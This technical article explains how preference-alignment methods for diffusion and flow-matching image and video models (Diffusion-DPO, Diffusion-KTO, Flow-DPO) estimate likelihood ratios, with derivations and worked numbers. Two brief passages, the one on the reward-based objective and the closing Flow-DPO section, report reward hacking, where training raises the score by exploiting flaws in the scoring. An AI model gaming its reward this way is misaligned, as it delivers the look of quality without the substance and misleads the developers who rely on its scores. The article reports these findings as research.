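# Approximating likelihood ratios in the preference alignment of diffusion models

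## Background: diffusion models, preference learning and the ratio between them

A diffusion model is a generative model that makes an image, a video or some other piece of data by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion and Imagen work this way. Developers first train such a model to imitate a very large dataset. Often they then train it further so that its outputs suit human taste, which may mean better-looking pictures or pictures that follow the prompt more closely. This later stage is preference alignment. Its best-known methods come from work on language models, and they depend on how much more probable the model in training makes an output than another version of the model does:

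$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_0\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid c)}$$

Here $x_0$ is the finished output, $c$ is the prompt, and $p_\theta$ is the model being trained, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The comparison model $p_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. This log-ratio is called the endpoint ratio. Computing it for a language model takes one ordinary pass through each network. It can't be computed this way for a diffusion model, so alignment methods for diffusion models estimate it.

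### Adding noise and learning to remove it

The forward process turns data into noise and has nothing to learn. At each step it shrinks the current image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise:

$$x_t = a_t\,x_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_t,\qquad a_t=\sqrt{1-b_t^2},\qquad \epsilon_t\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

The numbers $b_t$ form a schedule that the designer chooses in advance. Because sums of Gaussians are Gaussian, a single formula jumps from the clean image to any noise level:

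$$x_t=\alpha_t x_0+\sigma_t\,\epsilon,\qquad \alpha_t=a_1a_2\cdots a_t,\qquad \sigma_t^2=1-\alpha_t^2$$

After $T$ steps, typically about 1,000, almost nothing of the image remains.

Generating an image requires the reverse distribution, that of $x_{t-1}$ given $x_t$. Bayes' rule expresses it in terms of the distribution of all noisy images at each noise level, which is unknown. The model therefore approximates each reverse step with a Gaussian, $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal N(\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c),\,s_t^2I)$, whose mean comes from a neural network. As Lai, Song and colleagues explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on the theory, this works when each step adds little noise, since the true reverse step is then close to Gaussian. When a step adds a lot of noise, $x_t$ can have several quite different plausible predecessors, which one Gaussian cannot represent,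 so diffusion models use many small steps.

Most implementations have the network predict the noise instead of the mean. Given $x_t$, it outputs a guess $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$, and a fixed formula converts the guess into the mean:

$$\mu_\theta=\frac{1}{a_t}\left(x_t-\frac{b_t^2}{\sigma_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\right)$$

Each training step adds known noise $\epsilon$ to a clean image at a random noise level and updates the network to lower the squared error $\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\|^2$, called the denoising error. This error never reaches zero, because many combinations of image and noise produce the same $x_t$. The best possible network outputs the average of the noises that could have produced $x_t$.

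### The ELBO

The denoising error is related to the likelihood through a bound. Write $q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)$ for the probability that the forward process assigns to a whole sequence of noisy images. The likelihood of $x_0$ is then an average over forward sequences, and Jensen's inequality, which says that the log of an average is at least the average of the logs, gives

$$\log p_\theta(x_0\mid c)=\log \mathbb E_q\!\left[\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)}{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_q\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)}{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\right]$$

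The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It splits into one term per step. Each term compares two Gaussians, and when they have the same variance the comparison reduces to the squared distance between their means, and so to a denoising error:

$$\text{ELBO}_\theta(x_0,c)=C-\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\;\mathbb E_\epsilon\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\|^2$$

The constant $C$ does not depend on the network. The factors $w_t$ are the timestep weighting, and for $t\ge 2$ the algebra above gives $w_t=b_t^2/(2a_t^2\sigma_{t-1}^2)$. In DDPM, the 2020 model of Ho and colleagues, the variance $b_t^2$ rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, so the weight is near 0.6 at the second step and near 0.01 at the last. An error at low noise therefore counts about sixty times as much as an equal error at high noise.

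In practice, training usually drops these weights and treats every noise level alike. Lai and colleagues note that this leaves the ideal network unchanged, since the same average-noise prediction minimises the error at each level whatever its weight. However, for a given image and an imperfect network, the unweighted sum of denoising errors is no longer the ELBO.

The ELBO is lower than the log-likelihood by an amount called the ELBO gap. This gap equals the divergence between the distribution of noisy sequences that the forward process produces from $x_0$ and the distribution of sequences through which the model would generate $x_0$. Two models can have different gaps at the same image, so the difference between their ELBOs need not equal the endpoint ratio.

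### Velocities, and two ways of sampling

Many recent image and video models use flow matching, which describes the same passage between noise and data as a motion. A common choice moves along straight lines. With time running from 0 (data) to 1 (noise), the noisy image is $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$, and the velocity along that line is $\epsilon-x_0$. The network learns to predict the velocity:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\,\|v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(\epsilon-x_0)\|^2$$

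When one end of the path is Gaussian noise, flow matching is a diffusion model in different coordinates. A velocity prediction converts into a noise prediction through $\hat\epsilon=x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta$, so the squared noise error is $(1-t)^2$ times the squared velocity error. An estimate of the endpoint ratio built from denoising errors carries over to flow matching if the timestep weighting accounts for this factor.

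In continuous time the forward process becomes a stochastic differential equation (SDE), $dx=f(t)\,x\,dt+g(t)\,dw$, where $dw$ stands for an infinitesimal amount of random noise. Two equations can run it backwards. One is again an SDE, and the other is an ordinary differential equation (ODE) with no randomness after the starting point:

$$dx=\big[f(t)x-g(t)^2\,\nabla_x\log p_t(x)\big]dt+g(t)\,d\bar w$$

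$$\frac{dx}{dt}=f(t)x-\tfrac12\,g(t)^2\,\nabla_x\log p_t(x)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x\log p_t(x)$, known as the score, points towards more probable noisy images, and the noise prediction gives it as $-\epsilon_\theta/\sigma_t$. The factor of one half makes the two equations produce the same distribution of images at every noise level, provided the score is exact and the starting distribution is correct. Individual images still follow different paths under the two equations.

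With a learned score, the SDE and ODE samplers define slightly different distributions from the same network, so strictly speaking each has its own endpoint ratio. Individual steps also differ. A step of the usual numerical SDE solver draws from a Gaussian, so it has a probability density that can differ between two models, while a step of the ODE has only one possible result and therefore no such density.

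### From a reward to a ratio

Suppose a function $r(c,x_0)$ scores how good an output is for a prompt. Training for the highest average score alone can carry the model far from the pretrained one, as Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, point out. The usual remedy is a penalty:

$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb E_{x_0\sim p}\,[r(c,x_0)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big)$$

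The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the log-ratio of the model's likelihood to the reference model's, averaged over the model's own outputs. The penalty is therefore an average endpoint log-ratio, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

This problem has an exact solution. Define the distribution

$$p^*(x_0\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid c)\,\exp\!\big(r(c,x_0)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(c)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting it into the objective turns the objective into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)+\beta\log Z(c)$. The second term does not depend on $p$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum lies at $p=p^*$. The optimal model is the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by the exponential of its scaled reward. A small $\beta$ concentrates the model on the highest scores, at the cost of diversity and with more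 room for exploiting flaws in the scoring. A large one holds it near the reference model. An output that the reference model cannot produce at all stays out of reach at any $\beta$.

Read in the other direction, the same equation expresses the reward through the ratio:

$$r(c,x_0)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x_0\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

In this sense, any trained model is optimal for some reward, namely the scaled log-ratio $\beta\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$, which is called its implicit reward. The formula cannot be used directly because of $Z(c)$, an average of the exponentiated reward over everything the reference model might generate for the prompt.

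Preference data offer a way round it. Human raters seldom give reliable scores on an absolute scale, so datasets mostly record which of two outputs someone preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, turns scores into probabilities of such choices. For a preferred output $x^w$ and a rejected output $x^l$,

$$P(x^w\succ x^l\mid c)=\sigma\big(r(c,x^w)-r(c,x^l)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

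Only the difference of the rewards enters. The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate reward model to the choices with this formula and then optimises the generator against it. In their 2023 paper on direct preference optimisation (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues instead put the implicit reward straight into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both outputs belong to the same prompt, so both carry the same $\beta\log Z(c)$, and the subtraction removes it. What remains is a loss that contains only endpoint ratios:

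$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\right)\right]$$

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on each pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta=0.1$ and training has moved the log-ratio of the preferred output to $+3$ and that of the rejected output to $-2$, the margin is $0.1\times 5=0.5$, the implied probability of the recorded choice is about 0.62, and the loss falls to 0.47. Log-ratios of $-7$ and $-12$ would give the same loss, because their difference is also 5.

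An error in the estimated endpoint ratio does not affect DPO if it depends only on the prompt, because it cancels between the preferred and rejected outputs. If the error differs between the two outputs, it enters the margin multiplied by $\beta$, and the model is trained on it as though it reflected human preference.

### The other denominator: the old policy

DPO is an offline method because it learns from a fixed collection of comparisons. In online methods, the current model generates outputs, a reward function scores them, and the model trains on the result. This is attractive because the model learns from its own current mistakes instead of from images it didn't generate. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026), a paper on offline alignment, objects that online methods tie generation, scoring and updating together, which makes training expensive and hard to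 run in parallel.

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions $a$ in a state $s$. For a language model, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one); for a diffusion model, it can be one denoising step. The basic update raises the log-probability of each action in proportion to how good the outcome was. Subtracting a baseline from the outcome gives the advantage $A$. Using the advantage instead of the outcome makes the update less noisy without changing its average, because the average of $\nabla_\theta\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ over the policy's own actions is zero. The online tutorial *Preference Alignment of Diffusion and Flow-Matching Models* derives this step by step.

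Generating samples is the slow part, so developers like to take several updates from one batch. After the first of these, the model is no longer the one that produced the samples. Importance sampling corrects for the mismatch by weighting each action with a ratio:

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[h(a)]=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\!\left[\rho\,h(a)\right],\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

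The denominator is now the old policy, the recent copy of the model that generated the batch. If $\rho$ strays far from one, a few samples dominate the average and the update becomes erratic. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, limits this with a clipped objective:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,A\big)\Big]$$

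With $\delta=0.2$, the objective stops improving once the probability ratio rises above 1.2 for an action with a positive advantage, or falls below 0.8 for one with a negative advantage. Taking the minimum preserves the gradient when the ratio has moved in the wrong direction. For example, an action with a positive advantage still produces a full gradient if its probability has dropped to 0.7 of its old value.

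PPO usually trains an additional network to supply the baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for language models, gets it from the samples themselves. The model generates $G$ outputs for one prompt, and each output's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

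Four images with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 receive advantages of about $-1.34$, $-0.45$, $0.45$ and $1.34$. When GRPO is applied to language models, every token of an output shares that output's advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, and its original form adds a KL penalty towards the reference model, so a single training run can have both the old policy and the reference model as denominators of likelihood ratios.

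The two comparisons place different requirements on an estimate. A newer copy replaces the old policy with every batch, so $\rho$ returns to one each time, while the distance from the reference model can grow throughout training. DPO also uses the logarithm of the ratio, whereas PPO and GRPO use the ratio itself. The clipping band from 0.8 to 1.2 corresponds to log-ratios between about $-0.22$ and $+0.18$, so an error of 0.2 in an estimated log-ratio can determine whether a sample contributes to the update. In the DPO example above, with $\beta=0.1$, the same error would shift the margin by 0.02.

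### Why the exact ratio costs so much

None of this requires estimation for an ordinary language model, which is autoregressive. It generates text from left to right, and the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

$$\log p_\theta(y\mid c)=\sum_{k}\log p_\theta(y_k\mid y_{<k},c)$$

Given the full text, the network can process all positions at once. One pass gives every term of the log-likelihood sum, and a second pass, through the comparison model, gives the other log-likelihood. Subtracting one from the other gives the log ratio, exact up to rounding.

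A diffusion model can reach the same image by countless routes, and the probability of the image is the total over all of them:

$$p_\theta(x_0\mid c)=\int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;dx_{1:T}$$

Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates a compressed image of $4\times64\times64=16{,}384$ numbers. With 1,000 steps, the integral is over about 16 million dimensions. Sampling routes from the model and counting how many end at $x_0$ is infeasible, since practically all of them end at another image.

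A single route is manageable. Both models start from the same noise distribution, so the path ratio, the log-ratio of the probabilities they give to one whole denoising path, is a sum over steps:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

Each fraction on the right is a transition ratio, which online methods for diffusion models use in place of the token ratio. To obtain the endpoint ratio, one averages the exponentiated path ratio over the paths by which the reference model would have produced this particular $x_0$, then takes the logarithm. Preference datasets do not include such paths for their images. The distribution of paths that end at a given image generally has no closed form, and Lai and colleagues list the computation needed to sample from it among the reasons DPO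 does not transfer directly.

The ODE offers a route without the sum over paths. Because it is deterministic and reversible, exactly one trajectory leads to each image, and the density along it changes only as the flow squeezes neighbouring points together or spreads them apart. The divergence of the velocity, $\nabla\cdot v_\theta$, measures this spreading. Following the ODE from the image at time 0 to noise at time $T$ and adding up the divergence gives

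$$\log p_\theta(x_0\mid c)=\log p(x_T)+\int_0^T\nabla\cdot v_\theta(x_t,t,c)\,dt$$

This is the exact log-likelihood of the ODE sampler, apart from numerical error, but the divergence in the integrand takes a lot of computation. It sums the sensitivity of each network output to the corresponding input, which gives 16,384 terms for the compressed image above, and automatic differentiation needs roughly one backward pass per term at every solver step. Hutchinson's estimator replaces these passes with one or a few along random directions. Its estimate is correct on average, but its random error means the log-likelihood is no longer exact.

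Training on one preference pair requires four log-likelihoods. The two under the reference model never change, so a developer can compute them once and store them. The two under the trained model must be recomputed after every update, and training also requires their gradients. Computing those gradients means differentiating through the entire solution of the ODE, where they can vanish or explode. With 50 solver steps, a pair takes 100 network evaluations, each with at least one extra derivative pass, whereas a language model would need two evaluations. Diffusion-DPO (Wallace et al., 2024) avoids solving the ODE by comparing how well the two models remove noise from each image at a randomly chosen noise level.

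## How Diffusion-DPO turns the ratio into denoising errors

Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues first released in 2023, starts with the DPO loss and its two endpoint ratios and turns it, in five steps, into a loss that takes four ordinary network evaluations per preference pair. Lai and colleagues derive the loss at the level of whole denoising paths, and *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) gives the algebra line by line in an appendix. Most of the steps are inequalities with a known direction, but the fourth is an approximation that can err either way.

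### Step 1: the reward moves from the image to the path

The KL-penalised objective behind DPO rewards only the finished image. Diffusion-DPO introduces a reward $R(c,x_{0:T})$ for the whole path from noise to image, and treats the reward of an image as an average over the paths by which the model could have reached it:

$$r(c,x_0)=\mathbb E_{x_{1:T}\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_0,c)}\big[R(c,x_{0:T})\big]$$

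The raters saw only the images, so the assumption is that their choices reflect these averages. Averaging makes no difference if $R$ depends only on the last point of the path, because every path to an image then has the same reward. Lai and colleagues also allow rewards that build up along the way. In that case, the reward of a fixed image would change as the model trains, because the average is taken over the trained model's own paths.

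### Step 2: a penalty on paths replaces the penalty on images

The original penalty is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions of finished images. Diffusion-DPO uses the divergence between their distributions of whole paths, which is never smaller:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{0:T})\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T})\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0)\big)+\mathbb E_{x_0\sim p_\theta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\big)$$

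The prompt $c$ is in every term. *A Diffusion Model Framework for Unsupervised Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) uses the chain rule to prove this identity for a one-step diffusion model. *Diffusion Models Observe Only Gradients* (2026) derives the inequality from the data-processing inequality, by which discarding information, here the intermediate noisy images, cannot increase a KL divergence. The last term is an additional path penalty, which remains even when two models generate exactly the same images by different routes and so have no divergence between their images.

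The path problem has the same kind of solution as the original one:

$$p^*(x_{0:T}\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)\,\exp\!\big(R(c,x_{0:T})/\beta\big)$$

If $R$ depends only on the finished image, summing this distribution over all paths to each image gives the optimum of the original problem, so the larger penalty does not change the optimal image distribution. However, a diffusion model cannot match the ideal path distribution exactly, because that distribution favours starting noises that tend to lead to good images, while the model always draws its starting noise from the same Gaussian.

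Solving for $R$ and putting the trained model in the place of $p^*$ gives an implicit reward for paths, $\beta\Lambda(x_{0:T})+\beta\log Z(c)$, where $\Lambda$ is the path ratio $\log\big(p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)/p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)\big)$. The normaliser $Z(c)$ cancels between two images for one prompt, as it does in DPO, and the Bradley–Terry formula yields

$$\mathcal L_{\text{path}}=-\,\mathbb E_{(c,x_0^w,x_0^l)}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\mathbb E\big[\Lambda(x_{0:T}^w)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb E\big[\Lambda(x_{0:T}^l)\big]\Big)$$

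Both inner averages run over $x_{1:T}\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_0,c)$, the trained model's paths to the given image. This is already slightly different from DPO, since the average path ratio is larger than the endpoint ratio:

$$\mathbb E\big[\Lambda(x_{0:T})\big]=\log\frac{p_\theta(x_0\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid c)}+\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0,c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{1:T}\mid x_0,c)\big)$$

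The excess is zero if both models reach the image by the same distribution of paths. It also cancels out if it is the same for the preferred and the rejected image.

### Step 3: Jensen's inequality moves the average outside

Training directly on $\mathcal L_{\text{path}}$ is infeasible. It would require sampling the model's paths to a given image, which is difficult, and Lai and colleagues describe two more obstacles. The parameters $\theta$ determine both the path ratio and which paths are likely, so the gradient has to account for both effects and becomes very noisy. Each path also has hundreds of steps, and both models would have to evaluate every step for both images.

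The function $-\log\sigma$ is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its value at an average is at most the average of its values. Taking the average over paths out of the logarithm therefore produces an upper bound:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{path}}\;\le\;-\,\mathbb E\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\Lambda(x_{0:T}^w)-\beta\,\Lambda(x_{0:T}^l)\Big)$$

One pair of sampled paths now gives an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side. The bound is tight when the margin hardly varies from path to path, and loose otherwise. If half the paths give a margin of $+2$ and half give $-2$, the average margin is zero and the loss on the left is 0.69, while the average loss on the right is 1.13.

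### Step 4: artificially noised images stand in for the model's own paths

The paths still have to come from $p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0,c)$, which is intractable. Diffusion-DPO instead samples them from the forward process $q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)$, which only requires adding noise to the image. This assumes that the paths the trained model would have taken to generate the image resemble noised versions of it.

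What the swap does to the ratio is easy to write down. Averaged over forward paths, the path ratio is exactly a difference of two ELBOs, because $q$ appears in both and drops out:

$$\mathbb E_{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\big[\Lambda(x_{0:T})\big]=\text{ELBO}_\theta(x_0,c)-\text{ELBO}_{\text{ref}}(x_0,c)$$

*FlowCPO* (Han, Liao et al., 2026) describes Diffusion-DPO as using the ELBO as a proxy for the likelihood. The difference above deviates from the endpoint ratio by the difference between the two models' ELBO gaps, which can be positive or negative. *Inversion-DPO* (Li, Li et al., 2025) attributes large estimation errors to this substitution and recovers the paths by running the sampler backwards from the image.

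### Step 5: one random timestep stands for the whole sum

The path ratio is a sum of $T$ log transition ratios. Write $\Delta_t$ for the log transition ratio of the preferred image at step $t$ minus that of the rejected one. Instead of computing all $T$ terms, Diffusion-DPO draws a single $t$ uniformly and multiplies its term by $T$. The average over $t$ is then the full sum, and a second use of Jensen's inequality takes this average out of the logarithm as well:

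$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t\Big)\;\le\;\mathbb E_t\big[-\log\sigma(\beta T\Delta_t)\big]$$

The remaining work is Gaussian algebra. Given $x_0$ and $x_t$, the forward process leaves $x_{t-1}$ with a Gaussian distribution whose mean $\mu_q$ has a known formula. If both models use the same variance $s_t^2$ for their denoising step, the average log transition ratio over that Gaussian is

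$$\frac{1}{2s_t^2}\Big(\|\mu_q-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2-\|\mu_q-\mu_\theta\|^2\Big)=w_t\Big(\|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\|^2-\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\|^2\Big)$$

with the same weights $w_t$ as in the ELBO. Strictly, this puts one average, the one over $x_{t-1}$, back inside the logarithm. That only makes the bound tighter.

So the finished loss is an upper bound on a DPO loss in which ELBO differences replace the endpoint ratios, not on the DPO loss itself. The unlearning paper writes the final loss with a $\le$ sign, although its appendix marks the substitution of the forward process with $\approx$. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the same $\le$ sign before an intermediate version, written in log transition ratios, in which noised images have replaced the model's own paths. Nothing guarantees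 the inequality after that substitution, and the true DPO loss may not fall when the training loss does.

### The finished loss

The quantity that replaces the endpoint ratio is the denoising-error estimate:

$$S_\theta(x_0,c)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,\mathbb E_\epsilon\Big[\|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\|^2-\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\|^2\Big]$$

It is positive when the trained model removes noise from the image better than the reference model does. Training uses one random term of it at a time, which gives the Diffusion-DPO loss:

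$$\mathcal L=-\,\mathbb E\,\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\,T\,w_t\Big[\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t^w,t,c)-\epsilon^w\|^2-\|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^w,t,c)-\epsilon^w\|^2-\big(\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t^l,t,c)-\epsilon^l\|^2-\|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^l,t,c)-\epsilon^l\|^2\big)\Big]\Big)$$

The symbols are these:

- $c$ is the prompt, $x_0^w$ the preferred image and $x_0^l$ the rejected one.
- $t$ is a timestep drawn uniformly from 1 to $T$, the number of denoising steps.
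- $\epsilon^w$ and $\epsilon^l$ are the Gaussian noises added to the two images, and $x_t^w=\alpha_t x_0^w+\sigma_t\epsilon^w$ and $x_t^l=\alpha_t x_0^l+\sigma_t\epsilon^l$ are the results.
- $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ are the noise predictions of the trained model and the reference model.
- $w_t$ is the timestep weighting, $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty and $\sigma(\cdot)$ the logistic function. (The $\sigma_t$ with a subscript is a noise level.)

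The trained model should beat the reference by more at denoising the preferred image than at denoising the rejected one. Because the loss depends only on the difference between these two margins, it also falls if the model gets worse on both images, as long as it gets worse faster on the rejected one.

Computing the loss for a pair of images takes two evaluations of the trained network and two of the reference network, with no ODE to solve. The two images can have separate noises, as in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* by Wang and colleagues, or share one noise sample, as Lai and colleagues do to reduce random variation.

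Two published versions of the formula need care. In the last line of the unlearning paper's derivation, the reference error on the rejected image has a plus sign where it needs a minus, so the margin would not be zero at the start of training, when the two models are identical. Lai and colleagues finish with a simplified loss that leaves out $-\log\sigma$ and keeps only the weighted difference of errors. Han and colleagues point out that the same simplification in flow models can be unbounded below, because the model can keep lowering the loss by denoising rejected images worse and worse. With $-\log\sigma$ in place, the loss cannot go below zero, and its gradient with respect to the margin shrinks as the margin grows, falling to about 2% of its maximum at a margin of 4.

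### What β means after the constants are gone

In the derivation, $\beta$ is the weight on the KL divergence penalty. In practice it rarely has that meaning, because developers tend to drop $w_t$ and absorb $T$ and other constants into $\beta$. VeRL-Omni's *Diffusion-DPO* (2026), a documentation page for a training library, multiplies the unweighted difference of errors by $\beta/2$, with a default $\beta$ of 2000. The page's recipe for training the image model Qwen-Image to render text correctly sets $\beta$ to 100. That recipe trains online, generating 16 new images per prompt and using the ones a reward model scores highest and lowest as the preference pair.

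Neither number is comparable with the 0.1 in the language-model example. For a noise-predicting model with DDPM's schedule and 1,000 steps, the derived loss has the factor $\beta_{\text{KL}}\times1000\times w_t$, where $\beta_{\text{KL}}$ is the true penalty strength. A setting of 2000 gives a factor of 1000, so the two agree if $\beta_{\text{KL}}=1/w_t$. That value is about 1.7 at the lowest noise levels and close to 100 at the highest, so a constant setting corresponds to a different KL penalty at each noise level. The scale of $\beta$ also depends on how the squared error is computed. The error is a sum over all the numbers in the compressed image, and code that averages over them instead needs a $\beta$ 16,384 times as large to get the same margin for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

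More practically, $\beta$ can be read as setting how large a difference in denoising error counts as a clear preference. Suppose the trained model's error is 0.003 lower than the reference model's on the preferred image and 0.001 higher on the rejected image. The difference between these two changes is 0.004.

| Setting | Factor $\beta/2$ | Margin | Implied probability of the recorded choice | Loss |
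|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 2000 | 1000 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

At $\beta = 2000$ the pair contributes almost nothing more to training, while at $\beta = 100$ training continues to push the two errors apart. A large $\beta$ therefore keeps the model near the reference. If 73% of raters prefer the first of two images, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1, which requires an error difference of 0.001 at $\beta = 2000$ and 0.02 at $\beta = 100$.

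At the start of training, $\beta$ has the opposite effect. While the margins are still near zero, the gradient is proportional to $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ means larger first steps. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* compensates by dividing the learning rate by the same factor whenever $\beta$ goes up, starting from $3\times10^{-4}$ at $\beta=100$. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each update by the size of recent gradients, should remove much of $\beta$'s effect on step size anyway. The same paper also tests the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, where $-\log\sigma$ becomes nearly a straight line over the margins that occur, and training amounts to lowering one error and raising the other with nothing to limit either change. The images got somewhat worse, and prompts unrelated to the unwanted content began to produce different pictures.

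### Diffusion-KTO: likes and dislikes without pairs

Many websites collect likes for single images, and Diffusion-DPO cannot use them because it needs two images for the same prompt. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, adapt a language-model method named after Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Their method, Diffusion-KTO, maximises

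$$\mathbb E_{x_0,\,t}\;U\!\left(y\left[\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}-Q_{\text{ref}}\right]\right)$$

where $y$ is $+1$ for a liked image and $-1$ for a disliked one, and $U$ is an increasing utility function. The ratio it needs is the transition ratio of trained model to reference model, for one image at one random noise level. On a noised training image, this has the same average as a single term of the denoising-error estimate.

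A single image has no partner to compare it with, so the loss uses a reference point $Q_{\text{ref}}$. In principle, $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two models' denoising steps. The implementation averages the log-ratio over unrelated images and steps in the batch, and uses zero if the average is negative. Pairs cancel $\beta\log Z(c)$ exactly, but this correction is weaker because it uses one number for the whole batch. If the images for some prompt are all unusually good or bad, that offset stays in the loss.

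Li and colleagues tried three shapes for $U$: concave, convex, and the logistic function, which is convex for losses and concave for gains. The concave shape gives an objective close to that of Diffusion-DPO but without the pairs. The logistic function worked best. For training data, they split the pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2, a public preference dataset, into single images and counted an image as liked if it had won at least one comparison. This gave 237,530 liked and 690,538 disliked images. The model they fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.5 beat the released Diffusion-DPO model in 78% of comparisons according to ImageReward, a model that predicts human ratings, and in 62% according to PickScore. It won only 53% and 52% according to two other automatic judges. Human raters also preferred it. The experiment changed both the loss and the form of the labels, so it is weak evidence of how well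 either method estimates the ratio.

### Flow-DPO: velocity errors

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, carry the estimate over to flow-matching video models. Their dataset has 182,000 comparisons among 108,000 videos from 12 generators, with separate judgements of visual quality, motion and fit to the prompt. Flow-DPO still needs the endpoint ratio between trained and reference model for each video, and estimates it from velocity errors. Since the squared noise error is $(1-t)^2$ times the squared velocity error, the direct translation of Diffusion-DPO is

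$$-\,\mathbb E\,\log\sigma\Big(-\frac{\beta_t}{2}\Big[\|v_\theta(x_t^w)-v^w\|^2-\|v_{\text{ref}}(x_t^w)-v^w\|^2-\big(\|v_\theta(x_t^l)-v^l\|^2-\|v_{\text{ref}}(x_t^l)-v^l\|^2\big)\Big]\Big),\qquad \beta_t=\beta(1-t)^2$$

Here $v^w$ and $v^l$ are the target velocities, noise minus video.

The translation is correct, but Liu and colleagues report that training with it produced visual artefacts and reward hacking, in which the score rises because the model exploits flaws in the scoring. They attribute this to the small values of $\beta_t$ at high noise. At $t=0.9$, $\beta_t$ is a hundredth of $\beta$, so the errors of the two videos can move a hundred times further apart before the loss levels off. Replacing $\beta_t$ with a constant made training more stable and improved the results on all three qualities.

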